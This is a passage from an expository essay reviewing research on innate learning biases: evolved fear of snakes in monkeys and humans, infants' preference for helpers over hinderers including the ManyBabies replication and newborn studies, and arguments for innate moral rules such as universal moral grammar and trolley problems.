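Öhman and Mineka explain these findings by proposing that mammals have a fear module, a partly separate brain system for detecting threats and learning about them. They list four features of the module. It is selective, responding most readily to things that endangered the animal's ancestors. It is automatic, so it can start a response before the animal is aware of the threat. It is encapsulated, so conscious thought can do little to stop it once it has started. And it has its own circuitry, centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. They compare these features to the symptoms from which a doctor makes a diagnosis. No single feature proves that the module evolved for this purpose, since practice, for example, can also make a skill automatic.

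They also suggest why evolution would favour a bias over a ready-made fear. Choking is dangerous everywhere, so a built-in panic response to it always makes sense, but predators differ from place to place and from one century to the next. An animal born afraid of every possible predator would waste a lot of time avoiding harmless animals it could have fed beside. One that quickly learns which predators to fear can adjust to where it lives, as long as it doesn't have to learn by being attacked.

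### Experiments on people

Experimenters usually show volunteers pictures, follow some of the pictures with a mild electric shock, and measure how much the volunteers' skin sweats. In 1975 Arne Öhman and his colleagues found that a single shock after a picture of a snake was enough to make people keep responding to it through ten further showings without a shock, while even five shocks after a picture of a house were not. In most later experiments, though, people learned equally fast about both kinds of picture, and the only difference was in how slowly the response faded. Öhman and Mineka suggest that everyone learned too quickly for a difference in learning speed to show up.

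Öhman's group tested whether the effect was selective by using pictures to warn either of a shock or that it was time to press a button. When the pictures came before a shock, responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer than responses to flowers and mushrooms. The reverse was true when they came before the button task. Garcia and Koelling found the same kind of crossover, but the evidence here is weaker because people showed little sign of learning during training in the button task.

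People's fear of snakes could still come from culture, so several researchers compared snakes with modern dangers. Responses to snakes and spiders outlasted responses to electrical outlets in one experiment, and responses to snakes outlasted responses to guns in another. In a third, people learned about as well when a gun pointing at them came before a loud noise as when a snake came before a shock. Öhman and Mineka doubt that the gun result shows learning, because people reacted strongly to the pointed gun before any noise had followed it. Some also kept reacting to the pointed gun when a gun pointing sideways signalled the noise instead.

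The bigger problem is that the basic effect often fails to appear. In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether sweating responses to snakes and spiders are slower to extinguish. Only 10 of 27 tests were statistically significant, and they concluded that the effect replicates poorly. In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice objects that most small studies of a real but weak effect will fail to find it. After correcting what he considered errors in the review, he counted 11 significant results out of 26.

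Del Giudice then looked at the significant results alone. Their p-values clustered near zero, which suggests a real effect. If there were no effect and researchers had published only their lucky findings, the p-values would be spread evenly below 0.05. But the effect is small. He roughly estimates that it explains about 3.5% of the variance in responses that other factors leave unexplained, and only 1.2% when studies from Öhman's group are excluded. If the smaller estimate is right, a typical study of 54 people had a 27% to 54% chance of detecting the effect, and reliable detection would take 100 to 230 people. He thinks preparedness may be too weak to explain phobias, and he calls for large studies with analyses registered in advance.

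Results for angry faces are similar. Ney, O'Donohue and colleagues (2022), in *Angry and fearful compared to happy or neutral faces as conditional stimuli*, pooled 18 studies and found small to moderate differences in learning. The difference was larger between angry and neutral faces than between angry and happy ones, perhaps because neutral faces are less arousing. A 2013 review by Mallan, Lipp and Cochrane found that learned fears of threatening people are easier to change than learned fears of animals, so even if a single module handles both, it handles them differently.

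The evidence for the prediction about reasoning is weaker. Experimenters have tested it by telling volunteers, after training, that no more shocks will come. In a series of three experiments, this instruction reduced fear of pointed guns, and there were inconclusive signs that fear of snakes and spiders persisted. When the researchers compared the two directly, both fears fell by about the same amount. Pooled results from many other experiments offer no convincing evidence that people can learn a fear without noticing what comes before the shock. An existing phobia may still be automatic and hard to change by reasoning, but fears learned in the laboratory depend a good deal on what people know.

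### Is the bias about threats?

*Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases* (Stussi, 2025) raises a different doubt. It combined data from four experiments involving 247 people. Besides snakes and angry faces, participants saw positive images (baby faces, happy faces or erotic pictures) and neutral ones (expressionless faces or coloured squares). Responses to the threatening images faded more slowly than responses to the neutral ones, as Seligman would have expected, but responses to the positive images faded just as slowly.

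Stussi also fitted several models of learning to the data. The best was a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule with two learning rates, one for trials with a shock and one for trials without. The rate for shock trials did not clearly differ between the kinds of picture. The rate for trials without a shock was lower for threatening images than for neutral ones. It was probably lower for positive images than for neutral ones too, though the evidence for this was weak. This would explain how a fear can be slow to fade even if it didn't form quickly.

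Stussi proposes that people hold on to links between a shock and anything that matters to them, good or bad. The data come from four experiments that Stussi's group had already published, so they are not the new preregistered data that Del Giudice asked for. The analysis also left out 26 people because they had not learned to respond to any of the images that came before a shock. Even so, 247 people is far more than most studies in this field have had, and the similar results for snakes and babies are hard to explain if the bias is specific to danger.

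It also suggests an experiment on monkeys. Cook and Mineka compared reptiles only with flowers and a toy rabbit, and neither is likely to matter much to a monkey. If monkeys learned to fear a favourite food or an infant as fast as they learned to fear a snake, Stussi's explanation would fit them too. If they didn't, the case for a bias towards ancestral dangers would be much stronger.

### Expectation and attention

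Davey proposed in 1995 that fear of snakes arises and persists because people expect bad things to follow anything that looks threatening. This explanation does not require an evolved link between snakes and harm.

People do have such expectations. In 1989 Andrew Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed volunteers 72 pictures of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each picture at random, and a shock followed a third of the pictures of each kind. Volunteers who were afraid of snakes or spiders greatly overestimated how often shocks had followed pictures of those animals, but their estimates for flowers and mushrooms were fairly accurate.

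But expectation alone doesn't explain why snakes and spiders differ from modern dangers. In later experiments, people began by expecting shocks after damaged electrical outlets as well as after snakes or spiders. After seeing that the shocks were random, they corrected their view of the outlets but still overestimated how often shocks followed the animals. Öhman and Mineka interpret this as evidence of an evolved bias. But their article also reports that students, who did not normally show the bias for a picture of a man holding a knife, did show it after a rapist had been threatening women with a knife near their campus, and again after a widely reported fatal stabbing. Recent experience can therefore produce the same bias, and years of stories about snakes might do so as well. Davey's theory has more difficulty explaining the laboratory monkeys, which had heard no stories and showed no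 fear of snakes until they saw another monkey show it.

The psychologists Vanessa LoBue, David Rakison and Judy DeLoache argue instead that people are born with a tendency to notice certain shapes, such as the curves of a snake, and learn to fear snakes in much the same way as they learn other fears. Infants can pay special attention to snakes without seeming afraid of them. Öhman's own experiments partly fit this view, since people found snakes and spiders among pictures of flowers and mushrooms faster than they found flowers and mushrooms among pictures of snakes and spiders. The researcher Steven Byrnes has a related account of the fear of spiders.

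If snakes always attracted more attention, however, monkeys should also have learned about them faster when the reward was food, and people should have learned about them faster in the button task. Neither happened. The attention explanation could still hold if snakes stand out only when an animal is already frightened. Volunteers who feared snakes but not spiders, or the reverse, did find the animal they feared especially quickly. But an attention bias that operates only in frightening situations would produce the same selective learning that Seligman had in mind. Öhman and Mineka accept that evolution might have made some fears easy to learn through attention. LoBue and her colleagues would then be right that the innate bias is in attention, and Seligman would be right about how it affects learning.

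### From fears to values

A monkey that gives up food to stay away from a rubber snake has something close to a value. It has never been bitten, so it isn't avoiding a pain it remembers. It learned to fear snakes from other monkeys, and it would not have learned to fear flowers in the same way. This refutes the idea that animals learn to care about everything in the same way and with equal ease.

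The monkeys' fear of snakes may depend on an innate negative reward as well as a learning bias. Observers backed away and averted their eyes when they saw a terrified monkey on the screen, and Cook and Mineka treat this sight as playing the same role as a shock in other experiments. If monkeys find another's terror unpleasant without having learned to, the reward is innate. The experiments don't settle this, because the observers could have learned earlier in life that a frightened companion signals danger.

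A concern for others is harder to build this way, because cruelty and unfairness have no characteristic shape. A monkey can respond to the shape of a snake without understanding anything about snakes. But one child may push another to hurt him, to play with him or to get him out of the way of a bicycle, and the movement can look the same each time. To tell these cases apart, a child needs some grasp of what people want and intend, and without it a bias towards caring about harm would be of little use. The snake experiments can't show whether children are born with this understanding or have to learn it.

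## Core knowledge and infants' preference for helpers

The developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Kiley Hamlin disagree about when infants begin to understand helping. Spelke thinks people are born with some understanding of what agents want and of who is friendly with whom, but can't combine the two into an idea of helping until they are about ten months old. Hamlin thinks they recognise helping months earlier and already prefer those who help.

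### Spelke's core systems

In her 2022 book *What Babies Know*, Spelke argues for six systems of core knowledge, which deal with objects, number, places, forms, agents and social beings. Each supplies a few basic concepts. The object system, for example, treats objects as solid, which would explain why four-month-olds stare at a screen that seems to swing through a block. Spelke holds that these systems are innate and evolutionarily old, appear early, and don't change as a child grows up. She also holds that they work automatically and unconsciously, whatever the person believes.

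No single experiment can establish that a core system exists, so the case for one rests on finding the same abilities and limits in young infants, adults and other animals, including some animals with no relevant experience. In 2000 Spelke and Fei Xu found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Adults who have no time to count can make finer distinctions, but their accuracy still depends on the ratio between the two numbers. Since this limit persists after years of arithmetic lessons, adults probably still have the system they had as infants.

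Two of the six systems deal with other people. The agent system represents what someone is trying to do in the physical world, such as reach for a cup. The social being system represents who is engaged with whom, and imitation is one of its main cues. An infant needs both at once to understand helping, because a helper wants someone else to get what that person wants. Spelke argues that the systems compete for attention and that infants can't combine them until they begin to acquire language, at around ten months. She therefore denies that core knowledge includes an understanding of helping.

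Hamlin and a growing number of other researchers think there is also a core morality. It would let inexperienced infants pick out morally relevant acts, evaluate the agents who perform them, and predict what those agents will do next. An infant could have all six of Spelke's systems without caring about anyone, but core morality includes evaluations, so it would be innate content. But if Spelke is right, core morality is impossible, because an infant who can't represent the goal of helping can't approve of it. The most useful evidence therefore comes from infants younger than ten months.

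### The climber on the hill

Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known experiment in 2007. Infants watched a wooden disc with large plastic eyes, the climber, try to get up a steep hill. It slid back twice, first from a third of the way up and then from two-thirds. On the third attempt, either a helper pushed it up to the top from below or a hinderer pushed it down to the bottom from above. When it reached the top, the climber bounced up and down as though pleased. The helper and hinderer were a square and a triangle, and the researchers varied which was which. Infants saw the two endings in turn until they lost interest. An experimenter then offered them both shapes and noted which one they reached for.

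All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. Other infants chose the helper over a neutral shape that had done nothing to the climber, and the neutral shape over the hinderer, so they seemed to like the helper and dislike the hinderer.

To test whether infants simply like things that push upwards, Hamlin and her colleagues replaced the climber with a red disc that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Infants who saw one shape push this disc up and another push it down chose the two shapes equally often. The researchers concluded that the capacity to evaluate others is "universal and unlearned", but the infants had already had six months to learn, so the results do not establish that the capacity is unlearned.

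Hamlin's group later tested three-month-olds, who can't reach reliably, by measuring how long they looked at each shape. When shown the helper and the hinderer, these infants looked at the helper for about 13 seconds and the hinderer for 6. When shown a neutral shape and the hinderer, they looked at the neutral shape for 12 seconds and the hinderer for 3. They looked equally long at the helper and the neutral shape. The group took this to mean that infants start to dislike hinderers before they start to like helpers.

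In 2011 Hamlin and Wynn reported similar preferences with two other puppet shows. In one, a puppet struggled to open a box while another puppet either helped lift the lid or slammed it shut. In the other, a puppet dropped its ball and another either gave it back or ran off with it.

### Was it the bouncing?

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed that infants enjoy watching things bounce and dislike watching them collide. The helper and the hinderer both collided with the climber, but the climber bounced only after the helper had pushed it, so infants could come to like the helper without understanding that it had helped.

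The researchers first removed the climber's bounce and asked eight ten-month-olds to choose between the helper and a neutral shape that had gone up the hill without touching the climber. Seven chose the neutral shape. The researchers then showed three groups of 16 ten-month-olds different versions of the show. When the climber bounced at the top, 12 chose the helper. When it bounced at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, 12 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the infants split evenly. A result of 12 out of 16 isn't strong evidence alone, but the difference between the first two groups is strong evidence, because a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

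Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the Otago group's show had made the climber's goal hard to see. In the original show, she had fixed the climber's pupils so that it always looked uphill. In the new show, the pupils were loose and often rolled down to face the bottom. The new climber also moved at a steady speed, so it didn't seem to struggle, and it sometimes kept going up or started going down when nothing was pushing it. If infants couldn't tell that the climber wanted to reach the top, they had no reason to see anyone as helping it.

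Hamlin tested whether a bounce was enough to make infants choose the helper. She showed 48 infants aged 6 to 11 months a video from either her own laboratory or the Otago laboratory, and in both videos the climber bounced at the top. The helper was the choice of 20 of the 24 infants who saw her video but only 9 of the 24 who saw the Otago video, so a bounce was not enough. The Otago result doesn't fit Hamlin's own explanation very well either. She had suggested that infants who couldn't see the climber's goal would choose based on the bouncing, which would have led most of the 24 to pick the helper. The colours may have interfered, since only one version of the Otago video was available and its helper was always a red triangle.

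Her second experiment is more informative because she made new videos that separated the two cues. Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked uphill and never bounced, but not when it bounced without fixing its gaze on the top. Bouncing may well sway infants who don't understand what they are watching, but it can't fully explain the 2007 result.

### Helping or joining in?

Spelke's alternative is harder to rule out. A helper that pushes the climber up moves in the direction the climber was trying to go, and a hinderer moves the opposite way, so the helper also imitates the climber. In 2018 Spelke and Lindsey Powell reported that infants prefer characters who imitate others. An infant might therefore like the helper because it seems engaged with the climber, and could recognise this without understanding that either character wanted anything.

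The experiment on gaze counts against this, because the helper's movements matched the climber's just as well when the climber wasn't looking uphill. In a study by Enda Tan and Hamlin, only infants who had glanced at the hilltop while the climber was failing to reach it preferred the helper. Infants have also chosen a helper over a shape that made the same trip up the hill on its own. Brandon Woo and Spelke separated helping from imitation more directly. They led eight-month-olds to infer that a character wanted either to open a particular box or to get a particular toy. One puppet then did something that served this goal, and another did something that served the goal the character didn't have. The infants preferred the puppet that served the character's goal, even when it imitated the character less than the other puppet did.

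These infants could still have been responding to results, liking whoever happened to bring success. Hamlin points to three further findings. Eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that tried to help and failed over one that tried to hinder and failed. They also preferred a puppet that wrongly believed it was helping over one that helped without knowing it. And four- and nine-month-olds preferred someone who tried to share things out equally over someone who tried to share them unequally, though neither managed to give anything out.

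If these results hold up, Spelke's age limit is wrong. Two of the findings come from her own collaborations. But most of the experiments come from a few closely connected laboratories, and they require infants to notice much subtler differences than the hill experiment does. The results would be hard to believe if infants didn't reliably prefer a plain helper to a plain hinderer.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

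Other laboratories have had mixed results. In the original box show experiment, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated it with two teams of experimenters, one following the original as closely as possible, and neither team found a preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

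In *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, Margoni and Surian combined published and unpublished studies of infants from 4 to 32 months old. They estimated that 68% choose the helpful, comforting or fair character, or 64% after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish positive results and leave others unpublished. A rate of 64% is well above chance but far below 12 out of 12. The preference didn't grow with age.

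The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiments. Hamlin helped lead its fourth project, which made a new film of the hill show. The team tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents and could include 567 of them in the analysis. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 49.34% of the infants who saw the helper and hinderer chose the helper. Among those who instead saw an inanimate object being pushed, 55.85% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

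These percentages mean that 149 of 302 infants chose the helper. If the true rate for this film were 64%, we would expect about 193 to choose the helper, and a shortfall of 44 is far too large to be due to chance. Either Margoni and Surian's estimate is too high or something about this version of the experiment weakened the effect.

In *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”*, Lucca, Yuen and Wang (2025) correct the paper's report that infants who habituated, meaning that their attention to the show fell to a set level before the choice, were more likely to choose the helper or the shape that pushed upwards. They explain that the difference they had calculated applied only to infants who saw the inanimate object, and that there was no clear effect across both groups. The original report might have suggested that infants who didn't habituate hadn't seen enough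 of the show. The correction doesn't change the main result.

Michael Frank, a psychologist who works with ManyBabies, thinks the original finding and its later successes may have been false positives or due to some confound. But in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) he takes just as seriously the possibility that the problem was the project's film. All 37 laboratories showed the same film, so the project tested only one set of stimuli. If the action was too fast for infants to follow, for instance, testing a thousand more infants wouldn't have helped. He admits this explanation isn't comforting, because it would mean that a group of experts, including Hamlin, tried to design a film that would produce the effect and failed.

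McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review ten years of ManyBabies projects in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They say the null result could be due to the phenomenon, the method, or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Hamlin still thinks the preference is real. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) argue that it remains robust when the failed replications are averaged with the successes. In their first experiment, run over Zoom with a film of the stolen ball, 11-month-olds looked longer at the helper.

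The latest average does support her. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an update of the earlier meta-analysis prompted partly by the ManyBabies result, covers 4,036 infants and again finds an average of 64%, plus or minus three or four points. It finds no sign of publication bias, but larger studies reported smaller effects. This could be because small studies get published mainly when they succeed, or because they are run more carefully. Results also differed between live shows and films, but film alone can't explain the ManyBabies result, because 20 of Hamlin's 24 infants chose the helper after watching a film.

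An average of 64% across many different shows is compatible with no effect in one of them. It seems likely that some shows lead infants to prefer helpers, that the preference is weaker than it looked in 2007, and that nobody yet knows what makes a show produce it.

### Five-day-old infants

Even three-month-olds have had plenty of time to learn. Geraci, Surian and colleagues, including Hamlin, therefore tested newborns about five days old at a hospital in Catania (*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, 2025). Each baby saw two short films looping side by side for two one-minute trials, while a camera recorded where the baby looked.

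The characters were grey balls without faces. In one film, a ball on a slope twice moved upwards and slipped back, then a second ball came from below and pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball came from above and pushed it to the bottom. A control group saw the same pushes, but the ball being pushed never moved by itself. Each group had 18 newborns. Those who saw the first ball try to climb looked at helping for an average of 46 seconds and at hindering for 30, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at helping. In the control group, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. In another experiment, one ball either came up to another or started towards it and backed away. Again, 14 of 18 newborns looked longer at the approach, compared with 8 of 18 when the other ball was inert.

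The team then registered their methods in advance and repeated the helping experiment with 18 more newborns. Again 14 looked longer at helping. They had also planned to repeat the control, but the first author was changing universities and lost access to newborns. So the evidence that babies weren't simply attracted to upward pushes still comes from one group of 18. Oddly, that group looked much longer at the downward push in the first minute and had no clear preference in the second. The newborns who saw helping and hindering also had no preference in the second minute, although those in the replication did not change between minutes.

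With groups this small, 14 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 94%. Still, three groups in a row showed the same preference, and it is difficult to see how the babies could have learned it. Geraci and colleagues point out that people have approached a five-day-old to feed and cuddle her, but also to prick her heel for a blood test. She has almost certainly never watched one thing help another up a slope.

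It is less clear what the newborns responded to. Hamlin answered the bouncing objection by arguing that infants need to see the climber looking uphill to understand its goal, but the balls in the newborn study had no eyes. Five-day-olds would have had to infer a goal from movement alone, which infants of six months and older had trouble doing. A simpler possibility is that they liked seeing two things move the same way. In the helping film, the first ball moved up and then both balls moved up together, while in the hindering film the first ball moved up and was pushed down. The control doesn't test this possibility, because an inert ball makes no movement for the second one to match. Geraci and colleagues accept that the newborns may have preferred this sort of social alignment, so the result fits Spelke's view about as well as Hamlin's.

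They also suggest how an inexperienced baby could tell the two films apart. Parts of the adult visual system respond differently to figures that face each other and figures that don't, and even to helping and hindering. A newborn whose visual system worked this way might distinguish the films without reasoning about goals.

### How both results could stand

The newborns only had to look at a film while it was playing, whereas the older ManyBabies infants had to remember who did what, recognise both characters once they had stopped moving, and reach for one. An infant could find helping more interesting to watch but have no view about the helper afterwards. She could also have a preference that a single reach doesn't reveal, since infants this young often reach inconsistently or repeat their last movement. Such reaching would hide a weak preference, though it wouldn't explain why infants in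 other studies reached for the helper so often.

The newborns' films were also much simpler than the ManyBabies one. A preference for watching things move together might fade or give way to other interests within a few months. The newborn result may also simply be wrong. It came from small groups, as did the early hill results, which looked just as consistent. Showing the newborns' films to six-month-olds in many laboratories, and measuring both looking and reaching, would help decide between these explanations.

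### Could infants learn it by association?

Scarf and colleagues also had a broader complaint, borrowed from the psychologist Marshall Haith, who had argued in 1998 that infant researchers were too quick to credit infants with sophisticated thought. They suspected that the box and ball shows contained their own eye-catching events, which could be manipulated as easily as the bounce. They think association could also explain a finding that seems to require moral judgment, without any innate liking for those who punish. In that study, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that hindered a previously unhelpful puppet over one that helped it, as though they approved of punishment. Hamlin and her colleagues disagreed with Scarf's group. A general appeal to association is hard to test until someone specifies which events infants associate and how strongly.

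In *Moral masters or moral apprentices?* (2022), Deon Benton and C. Lapan built a connectionist model, a simple artificial neural network that learns by adjusting the strengths of the links between its units. The model had no moral concepts, only a general ability to associate agents with their actions, and it reproduced the pattern of choices in several of Hamlin's experiments, including the hill experiment. They concluded that infants might not need an innate moral core to behave as they do.

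The model shows that association could be enough to produce a preference for helpers, but not that infants acquire the preference this way. An associative account also has to start from some existing likes and dislikes. In Scarf's version, the helper becomes attractive because infants already enjoy bouncing and dislike collisions. If they were born with those likes and dislikes, the account replaces innate content with an innate reward. That is still a modest nativist theory, but it differs from one with innate content because an infant who learned from bounces would learn to like a hinderer just as easily, as 12 of the 16 infants did. If infants instead learned to enjoy bouncing, perhaps from being bounced on someone's knee, five-day-olds would have had very little time to do so, and the newborns' films contained no bounce.

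### Whether looking longer is valuing

Researchers interpreted four-month-olds' longer looking at the swinging screen as surprise, but newborns' longer looking at helping as preference. If the newborns were also looking longer out of surprise, that would mean they expect hindering. Nobody proposes this, but the looking times alone can't rule it out. McMillan and colleagues say that longer looking could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely distinguish between them. A current ManyBabies project is investigating why infants sometimes look longer at what is familiar and sometimes at what is new.

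Recordings of brain activity give some evidence that infants distinguish helpers from hinderers, but they don't establish that infants prefer helpers. In *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants' Sociomoral Evaluations*, Soleimani, Tan and colleagues showed the box scenario to 73 infants aged 6 or 12 months, then measured their responses to pictures of the two puppets. A response linked to social perception differed between helper and hinderer, while one linked to general attention did not, so the infants probably weren't just more alert to one of the puppets. But the social response was stronger for the hinderer, whereas an earlier study had found it stronger for the helper. Recordings made during the show also revealed no difference in the infants' inclination to approach between the helping and hindering scenes.

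Reaching is closer to a choice than looking is, but the infant gives up nothing by reaching. In 2016, Arber Tasimi and Wynn tested whether infants and children would give something up to favour a helper. A puppet that had helped offered them a small treat, and a puppet that had behaved badly offered a larger one. They tended to take the helper's treat unless the other was very much larger. This is closer to a value than anything infants have shown by looking. In their second year, toddlers also begin to direct their own kind acts towards helpers and their unkind ones towards hinderers, but by then they have had a year or more to learn that helpful people are good to be around.

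A young infant could make only limited use of such a preference. In two further experiments, Woo and colleagues showed 11-month-olds a puppet that behaved one way four times and the opposite way once. When the exception came last, the infants looked longer at the more helpful puppet in one planned analysis but not in others. Any preference may have arisen because they hadn't noticed the exception. When the exception came first, they showed no preference. Most people an infant knows are inconsistent, so she could prefer consistent helpers to consistent hinderers and still have little idea how to judge them.

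If newborns do attend more to helping, their attention may shape what they learn more than it reflects what they already value. A baby who watches helpful encounters for longer has more chances to learn who helps and what happens as a result. Her attention would then be part of an innate learning bias, like the early attention to snakes that LoBue and her colleagues describe. A concern for others could develop from this bias, as long as something made the outcomes of helping matter to her.

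Experiments on animals can remove almost all prior experience. Geraci and colleagues cite a study in which newly hatched female chicks, kept from seeing anything beforehand, may have avoided an aggressor more than its victim. They also cite one in which such chicks preferred to approach figures of hens facing each other over figures standing back to back. Chicks quickly imprint on whatever they first see moving, so they must be tested before they have seen anything. If the result with the aggressor holds up, it would be evidence that an animal can respond differently to attackers and victims without visual learning, and that this ability is old enough to be found in birds.

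But a chick would avoid an attacker even if it cared only about its own safety and not about the victim. An infant who reaches for a helper might likewise be choosing whoever is most likely to be useful to her. To show that she cares about the climber, an experimenter would have to find that she wants it to reach the top even when neither the helper nor the hinderer could ever benefit her.

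## Innate moral rules and the poverty of the stimulus

Some philosophers and psychologists think that children have moral principles that nobody taught them and that they couldn't have worked out from what they see and hear. This is a much stronger claim than that infants prefer helpers, since an infant can like a helper without having any rule about helping. A child with a moral principle can judge which acts are forbidden, including acts she has never come across.

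Sripada (2008), in *Nativism and moral psychology*, distinguished three models of how innate structure might shape moral norms. In the simplest, everyone is born with the same few fixed rules. In another, everyone is born with principles that have settings, and each culture determines the settings. In the third, people have no innate rules, only biases towards some norms over others.

### Fixed rules and rules with settings

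If people were born with fixed moral rules, anthropologists should find the same rules nearly everywhere. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz examines the most likely candidates and finds none of them convincing. Every society restricts harm somehow, but among the Ilongot of the Philippines a boy became a man by beheading an innocent person from the next village. Prinz disputes the defence that the Ilongot have the rule against harm but recognise more exceptions. He argues that "don't harm people unless there is an overriding reason" is empty unless someone can list the reasons in advance, since it would be just as true with any other verb in place of "harm".

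Standards of sharing vary too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Western players offer 45% on average. Among the Machiguenga of Peru the average was 26%, and the most common offer was 15%.

The best candidate for an innate moral rule is a ban on incest within the immediate family. Most societies avoid such incest, and it can harm the offspring. But an aversion to it could be innate without any innate moral judgment, because people can avoid something without having a rule against it. They avoid mouldy bread, for example, but don't blame anyone who eats it. If evolution gave people an aversion to sex with close relatives, they would hardly need a rule as well, and a survey that Prinz cites found explicit taboos on incest within the immediate family in only 44% of societies.

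None of this refutes the fixed-rule model, because people can override an innate rule. But a rule that societies override so often explains little about what their members value.

The model with settings comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles common to all human languages, and that some of these principles have a few possible settings. A language can put prepositions before nouns or after them, for example, and a child learns which order to use from the speech around her. Prinz compares such traits to the sex of the blue-headed wrasse, a fish that lives in harems. When the male leader dies, the largest female becomes male, so the environment determines which of two built-in options the fish develops.

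A moral principle with settings might be "don't harm x, unless P". Culture would supply x (family, neighbours, everyone, cows) and P (revenge, punishment, sport). This fits the Ilongot, but perhaps too easily, because if x and P can be anything, the principle fits every possible society. Chomsky's principle is informative because it allows only two places for a preposition. A moral nativist would likewise have to say which settings are available and find that no society uses others.

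Hauser, Young and Cushman (2011), in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, come closer to this when they discuss incest. They suggest that evolution set a default against sex with anyone whose genetic relatedness to oneself is between an eighth and a half, and that culture can change the default to some extent. This proposal is at least definite, but first cousins have a relatedness of an eighth, and Prinz cites an estimate that a fifth of the world's couples are married cousins, so culture would have to change the default very often.

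### The comparison with grammar

English speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to say which rule it breaks. John Rawls suggested in 1971 that moral judgment might be similar. Susan Dwyer, John Mikhail, and Marc Hauser's group have since developed the idea, and Mikhail calls his version universal moral grammar.

Much of the evidence comes from trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone on a footbridge can stop it by throwing a man in front of it. Either way one person dies and five live, but most people say that the bystander may turn the trolley and that it would be wrong to throw the man. Slides by Mikhail (2023) include an early experiment with 40 participants in which the difference was far too large to be due to chance. People had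 trouble explaining the difference, and one wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario."

Mikhail's explanation is that the man on the footbridge would be a means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track is a side effect. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he argues that people are intuitive lawyers who apply two rules without knowing it. One forbids intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact with someone who hasn't consented. The other, the principle of double effect, permits an otherwise forbidden act if the person intends only the good effect, the good outweighs the harm, and there is no better alternative. The bystander knows that the trolley will hit the man on the side track but doesn't need it to. Throwing a man off the footbridge works only if the trolley hits him, so double effect can't excuse it.

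The two cases also differ in that only the footbridge case involves touching someone. Hauser and his colleagues therefore wrote pairs of dilemmas to isolate three principles: harm is worse when someone causes it by acting than by failing to act, worse as a means than as a side effect, and worse with physical contact than without. The judgments of about 300 people, mostly from English-speaking Western countries, fitted the principles in 17 of 18 pairs. When the researchers asked for reasons, 80% of people could state the distinction between acting and failing to act, 60% the one about contact, and only 30% the one between means and side effects. Most adults seem to use this last distinction without being able to state it, so as parents they couldn't explain it to their children.

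### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's best-known argument for innate grammar is that children end up knowing rules that the speech they hear is too poor to teach them. The moral version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Children know a certain moral distinction, such as the one between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.
2. The evidence they have had fits other rules just as well.
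3. No general-purpose way of learning would lead them from that evidence to this distinction.
4. Therefore something innate and specific to morality must have narrowed down the possible rules.

Young children make some fine moral distinctions. Mikhail cites findings that three- and four-year-olds use a person's intentions to distinguish two acts with the same result. He also cites evidence that by five or six, children excuse someone who was mistaken about the facts but not someone who was mistaken about right and wrong. There is much less evidence that young children distinguish means from side effects. Sandra Pellizzoni, Michael Siegal and Luca Surian gave preschoolers trolley-style dilemmas in 2010, but mainly to study the effect of physical contact. Hauser's 300 participants had had many years to learn the distinction between means and side effects.

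It is also unclear whether the knowledge is specifically moral. Hauser and his colleagues accept that people use general abilities to understand actions, intentions and causes, but they think a separate moral faculty combines this information into a judgment. When they ask whether their three principles belong to the moral faculty or to the general systems that supply its information, they answer, "At present we cannot say."

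Emotion may also explain part of the trolley contrast. The same group studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that links emotion to decisions. These patients were more willing than other people to approve of throwing a man off a bridge to save five, though they judged less emotional dilemmas normally. If healthy people object partly because the idea of throwing someone horrifies them, their judgment doesn't have to come from a hidden law of battery.

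Dwyer's version of the argument uses the distinction between moral rules and conventions. Between the ages of two and three, children start to treat hitting someone differently from, say, wearing pyjamas to school. In the usual tests, people count a rule as moral if they judge that breaking it is more serious than breaking a convention, is wrong because it hurts someone, and would be wrong even with permission from those in charge. Parents don't explain the distinction, they punish both kinds of misbehaviour, and they bring up their children in very different ways. Yet children all over the world seem to learn the distinction.

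Prinz doubts that the tests pick out morality, because some breaches of convention are serious, such as going to work naked, and some moral wrongs are trivial, such as taking the last biscuit without offering to share it. Even if the tests are sound, he thinks children get plenty of evidence to learn the difference between moral rules and conventions. Parents tend to enforce moral rules by asserting their power and appealing to rights, and conventions by reasoning and appealing to social order. Other children laugh at a boy in pyjamas but get angry with one who starts fights.

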